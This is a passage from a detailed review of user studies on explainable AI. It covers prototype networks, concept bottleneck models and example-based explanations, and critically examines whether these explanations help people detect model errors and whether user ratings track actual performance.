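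To find out why people preferred one explanation, Buçinca and colleagues repeated the decision task in person with 11 people, mostly graduate students, who thought aloud as they worked. Eight preferred the similar plates, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. These preferences resembled those from the prediction task, even though the participants were making their own decisions.

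The comments show how each explanation could persuade someone. One participant took the similar photographs as a sign that the AI "had data backing it up". Another thought that an AI able to recognise steak probably knew more about the fat in steak than they did. Neither belief is a reason to think a particular recommendation is right.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made people analyse the explanations more carefully than they normally would, as the prediction task also did. That is plausible, but the participants were graduate students in a laboratory, who may have different preferences from online workers whether or not they talk. The study can't separate these two effects. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because if each person had had a 37% chance of preferring similar plates, as in the online decision task, eight or more out of 11 would have done so only about 2%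 of the time.

Many participants in these sessions said that errors were easier to spot with the similar plates, but they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when shown those plates, which goes against the main result. Some didn't notice that the plate in question differed from the other four, or thought it was close enough. Eleven people are too few to outweigh the online experiment, but their behaviour shows how a set of similar pictures could make a wrong answer more convincing.

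### How much the experiment proves

Buçinca and colleagues hypothesised only that ratings "may not predict" how well people perform with an AI. One clear counterexample is enough to support that, and the experiment provides one, at least for error detection. It can't show how often ratings fail to predict performance, because it compared only two explanations.

Each rating came from a single question, but noise alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the trust ratings, the helpfulness choice and the overall preference all favoured lists. A longer scale might have shown what people liked about lists. Someone who agreed that "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" could have meant that the AI seemed knowledgeable, or that its answers seemed safe to follow without checking.

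The result is also unlikely to be a fluke, because Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments with nearly the same set-up and report the same main results in terms of statistical significance. They give no numbers for the repeat experiments, so readers can't tell whether the 15-point difference shrank. Such a close replication also can't show whether the result holds for other subjects, explanations or users.

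The simulated AI is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to real models. Its errors came from misclassifying the food or misrecognising ingredients, and the explanations could expose them. A real concept bottleneck model can detect every concept correctly and still give the wrong label because its weights are poor, so a list of concepts would show no mistake. A real network may also retrieve "similar" images that look nothing alike to a person. The experiment therefore shows how people use explanations that can reveal errors, but not whether real explanations can reveal them, which may differ between lists and images.

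### Later tests of lists and examples

Later studies disagree about whether examples help people catch errors. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024), a study of mushroom picking, comes closest to testing concepts directly against examples. It had 501 participants and compared concepts extracted from a network, the most similar training images, and heat maps of the regions that influenced the label. The similar images generally improved decisions the most, which fits the food experiment. The effects varied by mushroom, and all three kinds of explanation worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong label or trust a right one.

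In the food experiment, people agreed with wrong advice less when they saw similar plates than when they saw lists. Two larger sets of results suggest the opposite effect. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on 659 people who identified handwritten digits and 665 who judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Inductive explanations, the category that includes similar plates, were the most persuasive in both tasks, even when the AI was wrong.

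Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify birds, first alone and then after seeing an AI's label. The AI was right on seven of 12 images. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, people who saw only the label kept their answer 89% of the time on average, compared with 79% for people who also saw similar images and 73% for people who saw similar images with the important pixels highlighted. The two groups that saw similar images, taken together, were significantly more likely than the label-only group to give up a correct answer. These two groups were also better at switching to the AI's label when it was right than people who saw highlighted pixels without similar images. In this experiment, similar images seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was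 right.

The studies may disagree partly because their examples showed different information. Casolin and colleagues showed similar images without their labels, so a close match could only make the AI's answer look more plausible. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), each example came with the true answer and the AI's answer. If the AI had been wrong about two similar cases, participants could see that it was unreliable here. The 26 participants predicted people's incomes or professions, and with examples they scored 71% on both tasks, above the AI's 62.5%. With explanations showing how much each feature or word counted, they scored 61% on incomes and 64% on professions. Cau and Spano, who studied stock trading in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (2023), concluded that the subject also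 matters and that designers should choose the style of explanation to suit the task and data.

### Later tests of ratings

The finding that ratings can mislead has held up better than the advantage of examples. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), a follow-up that again used food and a simulated AI, found that higher trust and preference ratings went with lower accuracy on the AI's errors. In the study of incomes and professions, 11 people preferred feature weights, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred feature weights had done better with examples. This result is suggestive at most, because each person made only eight decisions with each kind of explanation and seven out of 11 is close to half.

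Ratings can also miss a benefit. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful. The useful explanations significantly improved people's scores, but responses to the final survey did not differ significantly between useful explanations, empty ones and none. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), useful and empty explanations also left people equally satisfied. The two studies' designs are so similar that their results should not count as fully independent evidence.

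Ratings sometimes identify the best explanation. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested four ways of explaining a program that had learned by trial and error, by asking people to work out what goal it was pursuing. The explanation with the highest accuracy, 53.0%, also had the highest ratings. But the explanation with the second-highest accuracy, 34.9%, was rated lowest in every category, below two explanations with which people did little better than guessing. A designer who used the ratings to choose a second option would have rejected the only other explanation that seemed to help. Identifying a program's goal is a proxy task, so the study can't show whether the top-rated explanation would also have led to better decisions.

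## Prototype explanations and telling right predictions from wrong ones

The food experiment left open whether explanations from real models can expose errors. In the HIVE studies, Kim and colleagues tested such explanations with 950 Mechanical Turk workers, 50 in each of 19 studies, and found that people struggled to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

Two of the four methods they tested were prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoPNet adds up similarity scores, while ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each step, ProtoTree checks whether one prototype is present in the photograph, and the result determines which prototype it checks next, until it arrives at a species. The other two produce heatmaps. GradCAM highlights the regions that contributed most to an ordinary network's label. BagNet collects evidence from small regions of the photograph and highlights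 those that favour a given label.

### The agreement and distinction tasks

In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with the explanation for one prediction and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. Kim and colleagues counted each answer as believing or disbelieving the prediction, so guessing would be right half the time.

In the distinction task, participants saw four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different species, and picked the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. This was the main test because it made people compare competing explanations. Seeing only one encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for an answer one already has in mind.

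Neither task showed the names of the predicted classes. If people had seen the names, they could have answered from their own knowledge and ignored the explanations. This risk is greatest with everyday objects, because anyone can reject the label "toaster" for a picture of a hen without an explanation. It is smaller with birds, since few people can tell 200 species apart, but Kim and colleagues hid the bird names too.

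The table gives the results for birds.

| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | GradCAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people believed | 73.2% | 66.0% | 72.4% | 75.6% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 53.6% | 62.8% | 67.2% | 57.6% |
| Correct choices out of four, model right | 54.5% | 33.8% | 71.2% | 45.6% |
| Correct choices out of four, model wrong | – | – | 26.4% | 32.0% |

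Kim and colleagues read the second row as confirmation bias, meaning that people given an explanation tend to believe the prediction even if it is wrong. The evidence for this is weak for ProtoPNet. People believed 53.6% of its wrong predictions, but with 50 participants who differed widely, the margin of error is about ten points, so the true rate could easily be 50%. People clearly believed more than half of the wrong predictions only with GradCAM and ProtoTree.

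A firmer conclusion is that people were poor at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They believed ProtoPNet's right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. For ProtoTree the difference was only 3 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If a ProtoPNet labeled 100 birds, 80 of them correctly, and people treated its predictions as they did in HIVE, they would reject about nine of the 20 wrong labels and 21 of the 80 right ones. A user who discarded every label they disbelieved would therefore lose more than twice as many right labels as wrong ones.

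The 54.5% in the distinction task is well above chance, but it doesn't measure error detection, because the task for the two prototype networks included only photographs that the network had labelled correctly. In almost half of these cases, people found the explanation for some other species more convincing than the one for the right species. With the heatmap methods, Kim and colleagues also used photographs that the model had got wrong. On these, people's scores fell to 26.4% for GradCAM, no better than guessing, and 32.0% for BagNet. Scores with prototypes might fall in the same way, but HIVE has no figures for that.

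ProtoTree's 33.8% comes from a different version of the task. The tree has 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps to reach a species, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Participants therefore saw the network's path up to the last two steps and then decided whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present, which led them to one of four species. Confusion about decision trees doesn't seem to explain the low score, because people answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly. In the original agreement task for ProtoTree, people rated each match and judged 53.6% of predictions correctly. In a second version, they named the first step they disagreed with instead and judged 52.8% correctly. Neither figure differs significantly from 50%.

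### Whether the matches look alike to people

If a prototype explanation matches a wing in the image to a stored wing but a person sees no resemblance, the match gives that person no reason to accept the label. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar the matched parts were and compared the ratings with the network's own similarity scores. The correlation was close to zero (0.06) for ProtoTree. For ProtoPNet it was −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task, so if anything, people tended to rate matches as less similar when the network scored them higher.

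Neither ProtoPNet correlation is statistically significant, and their p-values (0.49 and 0.12) are consistent with each correlation coming from only about ten data points. With so few points, the true correlation could be moderately positive even where the measured one is −0.25.

### What people said about the explanations

Participants rated their understanding of the method three times on a five-point scale. The average was 3.7 after they read a description and 3.8 after the task, close to "good". Kim and colleagues then told participants their scores, and the average fell to 3.5. Several participants said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better. The fall was small, but it suggests that how well people felt they understood the method during the task was not a good guide to how well they were doing.

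At the end of the study, the extra accuracy that people required before giving up explanations rose with the stakes, from an average of 6.2 points for identifying birds to 8.2 for a grocery checkout and 10.9 for self-driving cars. They had already seen their scores, so they still wanted explanations after learning that they had not done very well with them. This seems like too much accuracy to give up for help in catching errors. In the example above, people using ProtoPNet would have rejected more right labels than wrong ones, and they would have given up accuracy as well. But their answers may reflect a general wish for explanations more than an opinion of the ones they had just used.

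HIVE shows that people can feel they understand an explanation fairly well, and want to keep it, while using it poorly. It doesn't establish a gap in the strict sense, because these averages combine all the methods and can't show whether people gave higher ratings to the methods that helped them more.

### What the missing comparison leaves open

HIVE has no label-only condition. Kim and colleagues compared people's scores with chance instead, reasoning that someone with neither a class name nor an explanation would have no relevant information. This comparison is sound for the distinction task, in which a person without explanations could only guess among four unnamed options.

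It works less well for the agreement task. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions, including wrong ones. But people who already believe an AI is usually right would accept most of its predictions without an explanation, so the prototypes may account for little of the 53.6%.

Hiding the names also makes the task unlike real use. A birdwatcher who reads "Le Conte's sparrow" can look up the species and compare it with the bird, and may catch a wrong prediction that way even without prototypes. HIVE measures how much people can learn from an explanation alone, which may be more or less than the explanation adds when they also have the label.

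The participants were lay people with little knowledge of machine learning, and they saw ProtoPNet's matches without the scores and weights. The full displays would probably have been harder for these participants, though an expert might have been able to use them. Kim and colleagues say that an ideal study would involve experts in a real application, such as ornithologists choosing between methods for identifying birds.

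### Objections to HIVE

A year after HIVE appeared at a conference, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticised its design and proposed another in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They point out that HIVE covered only two prototype networks and used a single set of photographs for both. This limits how widely HIVE's results apply, but the results still hold for ProtoPNet.

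Davoodi and colleagues also consider fine-grained ratings unreliable because people disagree about what each point on a scale means. This objection counts against HIVE's similarity correlations but hardly affects its main results. Participants in the distinction task simply chose one of four options, and the belief figures depend only on which side of the scale a person chose.

They also object that HIVE used bird classes that its participants could not be expected to know. Participants didn't have to name any species, but the objection has some merit. Lay people may overlook a difference between two wing patterns that an ornithologist would notice at once, so the scores partly reflect how hard the birds are to tell apart.

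Their complaint about the pictures is more serious. ProtoPNet marks each matched part with a rectangle, which can cover much more than the area the network responded to. In one example, the network responded to the background, but the rectangle also included part of the subject. Someone who judged the whole rectangle would have been judging more than the network responded to, and more exact outlines might have raised HIVE's scores. But ProtoPNet's designers used rectangles themselves, so HIVE tested the explanations in the form available.

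Finally, Davoodi and colleagues argue that HIVE departed from the way the networks work, because it sorted the prototypes by species and hid the similarity scores. But showing the scores would have made the distinction task a test of the network's accuracy instead of people's ability to check it. ProtoPNet chooses the species with the highest total, so people who followed the scores would nearly always have picked the network's choice. They would have scored close to 100% on HIVE's ProtoPNet photographs, where that choice was always right, and close to zero on photographs that the network had mislabelled.

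### The alternative design

Davoodi and colleagues ran a three-part evaluation of six prototype networks, using pictures of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. The first two parts also included ACE, a method that extracts concepts from images without classifying them.

In the first part, people looked at a prototype, shown as a marked region of a training image, and judged whether it was a good reason to say, for example, "this is a bird". They accepted 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes, 89.6% of ProtoTree's and 95.2% of those from another network, TesNet.

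In the second part, people judged whether a prototype and the matching region of a new picture showed the same thing. They accepted only 40.4% of matches for ProtoPNet, 35.0% for ProtoTree and 43.0% for TesNet. This supports HIVE's finding about similarity, using simple choices instead of the ratings that Davoodi and colleagues distrust. People approved of nine in ten of ProtoTree's prototypes but only about a third of its matches, so a prototype's appeal is a poor guide to how well the network uses it.

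Networks can be accurate even when pictures match the prototypes poorly. Davoodi and colleagues explain that a picture only has to be closer to the prototypes of the right class than to those of the other classes, even if it resembles none of them closely. TesNet classified seven kinds of cats and dogs with about 88% accuracy using just seven prototypes, although the matches looked very different from each other.

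In the third part, people saw a network's ten strongest prototypes for a picture, each with a class number and a relative score, and guessed which class the network had chosen. They were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet, at least 85% for three of the other networks, and only 48.8% for ProtoPool, whose prototypes can belong to several classes.

The 96.0% doesn't contradict HIVE's 54.5%. People could work out ProtoPNet's answer from the class numbers and scores, perhaps without looking at the bird, and a matching answer counted as correct even if the network had mislabelled the bird. Davoodi and colleagues also left out pictures for which the ten strongest prototypes weren't enough to reproduce the network's decision. Their result shows that people can follow how ProtoPNet arrives at a label, but none of the three parts tests whether people can tell that the label is wrong.

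### Later tests with lay people

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, reported more encouraging results from a study that did include label-only support. Their models compare a picture with training images patch by patch. The explanation is up to five training images with the five best-matching patches marked on each. About 60 people per method judged whether labels were right, and half of the labels were wrong. Everyone saw the class name and, just before each trial, sample images of that class. People in the label-only condition also saw the model's confidence score, but no explanation.

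Marked patches helped people reject wrong labels more accurately than any other method in the study. People shown the patches were also more accurate overall than people shown whole training images chosen as neighbours, which suggests that the patches conveyed something useful and didn't just make people more suspicious. People and the model together also achieved complementary performance when the model labelled the pictures it was confident about and people judged the rest. However, the label-only group judged a different model's predictions on a different sample of pictures, so differences from that group may not be due to the explanations alone.

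Results from a newer method were worse than HIVE's. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, added prototypes to already trained networks and repeated the agreement task with 60 people per set of pictures. They also list results for InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method.

| | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, birds | 61.1% | 70.6% |
| EPIC, everyday objects and animals | 63.7% | 55.3% |
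| InfoDisent, birds | 80.7% | 57.3% |
| InfoDisent, everyday objects and animals | 60.2% | 44.7% |

People shown EPIC's explanations of birds believed wrong predictions more often than right ones. Networks tend to confuse species that look alike, so the prototypes for a wrong species may be nearly as convincing as those for the right one. That would explain why people did no better than chance, but not why they did worse. InfoDisent's results for birds resemble HIVE's for ProtoPNet, except that people believed both right and wrong predictions somewhat more often.

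The following year, in *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers compared EPIC and InfoDisent with a new method that generates artificial pictures as prototypes. They asked people how similar the prototypes were to the input, how coherent they looked and which method explained the picture best. They also had people choose between an explanation built from classes that strongly activated the network and one built from random classes, and 73% of the choices on everyday objects and animals were correct. None of these tasks required people to spot a wrong prediction, even though the 2025 study had shown that people did badly at this. *DisParQ* (2026) followed HIVE in testing people instead of relying on automatic scores, but its 120 participants rated the consistency of prototypes and picked out the region of a new image that the model had matched to one.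 Those questions are also about the model, and a person could answer them all correctly and still accept every wrong label.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to testing error detection. They asked two groups of 25 people whether a simulated racing car would drive safely in 20 situations. One group saw prototypes, which were typical situations for each driving action, and the other learned only that the car had trained on millions of simulations. Both groups gave similar ratings to the ten safe situations. In the ten where the car failed, the group with prototypes rated its safety more accurately than the other group, which tended to overestimate it. Prototypes did not make people more confident overall, so a trust rating would seem to miss this benefit. However, all the failures happened on modified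 tracks with new road types and red obstacles. The prototypes may have helped mainly by showing what a normal track looks like, in which case they might not help with failures in familiar surroundings.

### Tests with clinicians

Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) included both a label-only condition and ratings in their study of six radiologists, *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*. The radiologists saw 36 lung nodules, each with a model's estimate of how likely it was to be malignant. The model was wrong half the time. For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the estimate. For another 12, they also saw scores for attributes such as roundness and margin sharpness, which makes this a concept explanation. For the last 12, they saw the estimate, the scores and an example image for each attribute.

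The radiologists did best with the attribute scores and example images together when the estimate was right, but when it was wrong, they did worse with both than with the estimate alone. Adding only the attribute scores made little difference when the estimate was wrong. The radiologists' confidence in wrong estimates also tended to rise as they were given more explanation. Yet three of the six said that the example images had helped them judge malignancy, and four said that the images made their work easier. This fits the pattern of people valuing an explanation that makes them worse at catching errors, but the evidence is slight. Each condition had only six wrong estimates, and the nodules differed between conditions, so a few difficult cases could have caused the drop in performance.

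Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found no rise in trust. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with the predictions of an adapted ProtoPNet, and then with its prototypes as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with predictions and to 14.3 with explanations, but the second fall was not statistically significant. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5 with explanations, also not a significant change. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had used its predictions unchanged.

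The effect of the explanations varied widely between clinicians. One clinician's error fell by 7.1 days and another's rose by 4.6. With so much variation, the average effect could be anything from a reduction in error of about four and a half days to an increase of nearly two. The explanations also always came last, so practice may account for some of any gain. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve (the correlation between helpfulness ratings and change in error was −0.74). Unlike participants in HIVE, they seem to have had a fair idea of whether the explanations were helping them, but only after using them. Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues had recorded beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit.

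## Concept bottleneck models as an aid to decisions

A concept bottleneck model lets people change a concept and see whether the label changes too. A prototype network shows them which parts of a picture it matched, but they can't correct a match that looks wrong. Koh et al. had shown only that correcting concepts works when a program supplies the true values. Furby et al. and Bogani et al. tested whether people who make the corrections themselves reach better decisions.

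### Clinicians diagnosing skin images

Furby and colleagues asked their 12 clinicians whether each of ten photographs showed a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). The model predicted 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Clinicians could intervene on a concept by moving its slider, which ran from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the image regions behind the model's concept predictions.

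Seven clinicians moved at least one slider and five never did. Those who did were right in 55 of 70 diagnoses (78.6%), and the others in 39 of 50 (78.0%). Their causability scores were also close, at 0.68 and 0.67. Neither ratings nor performance differed much between the groups, so there was no gap between the two measures, although a real difference could easily be missed with only 12 clinicians.

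Together the 12 clinicians were right 78.3% of the time, eight percentage points more often than the model. They might have scored 78% without any AI, so this isn't evidence of complementary performance.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of how often the clinicians caught the model's errors. The clinicians agreed with the model's initial label in 77.5% of their answers and were right in 78.3%. There were two possible diagnoses, and the model was right on seven of the ten images. Together, these figures imply that the clinicians accepted about 90% of the right labels and about half of the wrong ones. The estimate for wrong labels rests on only three images, and nobody knows how many errors the same clinicians would have caught with the label alone.

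Furby and colleagues take a more favourable view of the sliders. When a clinician moved one, the final diagnosis matched the model's initial label 65.6% of the time, close to the model's accuracy of 70%. When the clinician left the sliders alone, it matched 81.8% of the time. They conclude that interventions help people trust the model about as much as it deserves. But a person can agree with seven out of ten labels from a model that is 70% accurate by accepting all three wrong ones and only four of the seven right ones. The clinicians also decided when to use the sliders, and may well have used them because they already doubted the label.

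The clinicians' changes generally made the concept values more accurate but did not make the model's label more accurate. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the label. Many weren't meant as corrections. In 45 cases, a clinician moved a slider to a middling value or moved the same one repeatedly, perhaps to see what the model would do. Furby and colleagues also suspect that the model relied on different concepts from the ones clinicians care about, in which case correcting the clinicians' concepts would rarely change the label.

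### Blackjack players

The blackjack experiment had the label-only groups that the skin study lacked. Each of the 104 players played one game alone and 14 with a model that suggested whether to take another card, stop or surrender. Its concepts described the player's total, whether an ace counted as 11, and the dealer's cards. Furby and colleagues scored every move against a published strategy guide, so luck did not affect accuracy. One version of the model was right 98.9% of the time and the other 81.3%. (Their discussion of the results gives 99.8% and 96.4%, but those are the accuracies of the concepts, not of the suggested moves.)

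| Support | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Label plus concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts with sliders, player never used them | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts with sliders, player used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and heat maps, player never used the sliders | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and heat maps, player used the sliders | 83.4% | 86.6% |

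Concepts that players could only read were associated with gains of 6.4 points for the accurate model and 3.3 for the inaccurate one. The combined gain was just significant (p = 0.042) in a one-tailed test, which can detect only improvement, not harm. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is encouraging but weak.

Ratings were also slightly higher with concepts. With the inaccurate model, players who saw concepts gave an average causability score of 0.74, and players who saw only the label gave 0.71. The difference was about as small with the accurate model. Both ratings and performance rose if these differences are real, but only performance rose if they are noise, which is quite possible because the label-only players had no explanations to rate.

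Of the 52 players who had sliders, 23 used them, on a total of 60 moves. Furby and colleagues report that interventions increased agreement with the model (p = 0.041), which they treat as a sign of trust. On those 60 moves, players agreed with the model's initial suggestion 76.7% of the time, almost the same rate as on moves without interventions (77.1%). They agreed with its final suggestion, after their own changes, 83.3% of the time, which is only four more moves. The increase may have little to do with trust, since a player who adjusts the sliders until the model recommends standing, and then stands, has changed the recommendation to match their own view.

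Interventions did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.27). The printed averages are 83.3% for players who intervened and 84.7% for the rest, although the text describes a trend in favour of interventions. Furby and colleagues appear to have swapped the two labels. The average for all 104 players is 83.6%, which fits only if the 23 players who intervened averaged 84.7% and the 81 who did not averaged 83.3%. Players who intervened therefore scored 1.4 points higher on average.

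The gain was larger for players with the inaccurate model, as one would hope, because a model that makes more mistakes gives people more to correct. Those who used the sliders scored 84.3%, or 86.6% if they also had heat maps, both above the model's own 81.3%. But the 23 players who intervened were spread over four groups, and they may have been better or keener players to begin with.

Players who used the sliders to probe the model rated the explanations lower, at 0.70 on average, even though they played at least as well as players who left the sliders alone. The four groups with sliders averaged 0.75 overall, so the players in those groups who didn't use them must have averaged about 0.79.

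### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran a much larger test with all four conditions. Besides the sparrow study, which had 342 participants after exclusions, they asked 363 people to sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent. The email model used three signs of fraud (a problem alert, time pressure and a request to interact with an attachment) and three signs of legitimacy (an update notification, an operational tone and a request for a reply). The researchers removed the senders' addresses because a suspicious address reveals a fraud and the model had no concept for it. As with the sparrows, every participant saw ten items, and the model was wrong on two.

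The table gives participants' accuracy. The figures marked "about" follow from the other two figures for the same group and could be off by four or five points because of rounding.

| Support | Emails, overall | Emails, model wrong | Sparrows, overall | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | – | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 55% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
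| Label plus concepts | 83% | 68% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Concepts that people can change | 83% | – | 83% | 89% | 60% |

On the emails, all three kinds of AI support significantly raised overall accuracy, with no significant differences among them. When the model was wrong, though, people who could read its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). Each person saw two model errors, so the concepts helped about one person in four avoid a mistake. Because the model was wrong on only a fifth of the emails, this 13-point difference adds just 2.6 points to overall accuracy.

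The concepts seem to have undone harm caused by the label more than they added to people's own ability. On the emails that the model got wrong, people without AI did about as well as people with concepts. The label alone apparently pulled people towards wrong answers, and the concepts gave them a reason to resist. People who could also change the concepts scored between the other two AI-supported groups on these emails and did not differ significantly from either.

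With the sparrows, both groups with concepts were significantly more accurate than the group without support, while the label-only group was not. The direct comparisons do not establish that concepts are better than a label alone, because the differences of three and four points were far from significant (p = 1 and p = 0.637 after correction for multiple tests). The gains over no support came entirely from birds that the model labelled correctly. On birds it mislabelled, all three groups with AI support did worse than people working alone, though not significantly. If fixed concepts helped at all with the sparrows, they did so by leading people to accept correct labels, whereas with the emails they helped people reject wrong ones.

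In both studies, participants in the two concept conditions read a description of each feature and learned which class it suggested, for instance that a striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow. The other participants received no such guide. Some or all of the concept groups' advantage might therefore have come from this short lesson in telling the classes apart, rather than from the explanation of each label. Giving the same guide to a label-only group would have separated the two effects.

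Uneven exclusions probably biased the result in the opposite direction. Of the 196 people who failed an attention check in the sparrow study, 130 had no AI support and only nine had concepts they could change. The unaided participants who remained may have been unusually careful, which would make the benefit of AI support look smaller than it was.

### The people who changed the concepts

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). The others mostly used the feature as intended, to correct wrongly detected concepts. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. In the email study, where it is harder to tell whether a concept is present, the figures were 22% and 9%.

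When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never intervened, accuracy in the interactive sparrow condition rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). This is their main evidence that interventions improve on a label alone, but it has a self-selection problem because participants were assigned to a condition and then chose whether to intervene. If the 56 who intervened averaged 86% and all 86 averaged 83%, the 30 who never intervened averaged about 77%.

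Suppose that clicking had no effect, and that careful people both click more and know more about birds. The careful people would still average 86% and the rest 77%. The label-only group would contain both kinds of people, but nobody could tell them apart because there was nothing to click on. Comparing the 86% with the label-only average would therefore compare careful people with a mixture of careful and careless ones. The fair comparison keeps everyone in the condition they were given, and the resulting difference, 83% against 79%, is not significant.

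Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement with the emails. Their detailed results weaken this defence. In the email study, leaving out inactive people raised the odds of a right answer with changeable concepts from 1.65 to 2.04 times the odds without support. In the sparrow study, it raised them from 1.98 to 2.69 times, a somewhat larger improvement. Care might also matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

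Comparing birds instead of people gives better evidence. In the interactive condition, participants were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. The difference remained large in a statistical model that accounted for differences in people's accuracy and birds' difficulty. But participants chose which birds to intervene on. Someone who can clearly see that a bird's chest is striped is likely both to correct the concept and to name the bird, and might have named it correctly without changing any concepts.

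It is also unclear whether active users were better at catching errors. They were right on 65% of the birds that the model mislabelled, compared with 60% for the whole interactive group, and Bogani and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to this difference. But compared with the label-only group, active users did significantly better only on birds that the model labelled correctly (91% against 85%). Those birds were four times as common as the mislabelled ones, so they also contributed more to the total.

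### Trust that did not rise

Neither study found that concepts raised trust. After the ten items, participants with AI support rated their trust from 1 to 7 on a version of Hoffman and colleagues' scale, and the averages did not differ significantly between the three kinds of support. Participants with changeable concepts were more confident about the sparrows than those without support, but not more confident than those with the label alone.

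With the emails, accuracy on the model's errors rose but ratings did not. This reverses the usual account, in which people like an explanation that does not improve their performance. For both the emails and the sparrows, neither overall accuracy nor ratings rose significantly compared with the label alone. Bogani and colleagues asked about trust and confidence but not about liking or helpfulness, so their participants might still have preferred the version with concepts.

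Active users even gave lower ratings than the label-only group to the statement that the system can perform the task better than a novice. Their median rating was 3.5 against 4 with the emails, and 4 against 5 with the sparrows. Yet the statement was true if the participants count as novices, since the model was right on 80% of the items and people without support on 76% and 73%. One plausible reason is that a model looks less competent when people can see it miss a striped chest than when they see only its label. But sceptical people may be more inclined to test a model, so this comparison has the same self-selection problem as the 86% figure.

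Wrong concepts may also make people trust a model less than it deserves. When the model labelled a sparrow correctly but got some of its features wrong, people who could only read the concepts seemed more likely to reject the label as the number of wrong features rose, while people who could change the concepts did not. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the trend in the first group was too uncertain to be established. Bogani and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory.

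### Named features in melanoma diagnosis

Trust did rise in an earlier experiment with a similar system. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a model to detect characteristics that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines. The model diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma characteristics, and a mole otherwise. The researchers asked 116 clinicians to diagnose images first without AI, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named the characteristics, marked where they were and gave the model's confidence.

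Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with the diagnosis alone and 73.2% with the explanation. The difference between the last two was not significant (p = 0.34). But clinicians' trust in the model's decisions was 17.5% higher with the explanation than with the diagnosis alone, and their confidence in their own diagnoses was 12.3% higher. Their agreement with wrong diagnoses went from 63% to 67.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.126) but is no sign of better error detection.

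In a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with an explanation as well (p = 0.013), an improvement of a little under half a diagnosis per person. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the result was better than in the earlier study partly because the newer model was more accurate and showed only the explanation it was most confident about, instead of every characteristic it detected. They also suggest that it helped that the dermatologists didn't have to rate their trust and confidence while diagnosing. The study therefore has no such ratings to compare with the gain in accuracy.

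In both melanoma experiments, as in Nicolson and colleagues' ultrasound study, participants saw the explanations last, so some of the gains in accuracy and confidence may come from seeing the same images a second time.

### When concepts help

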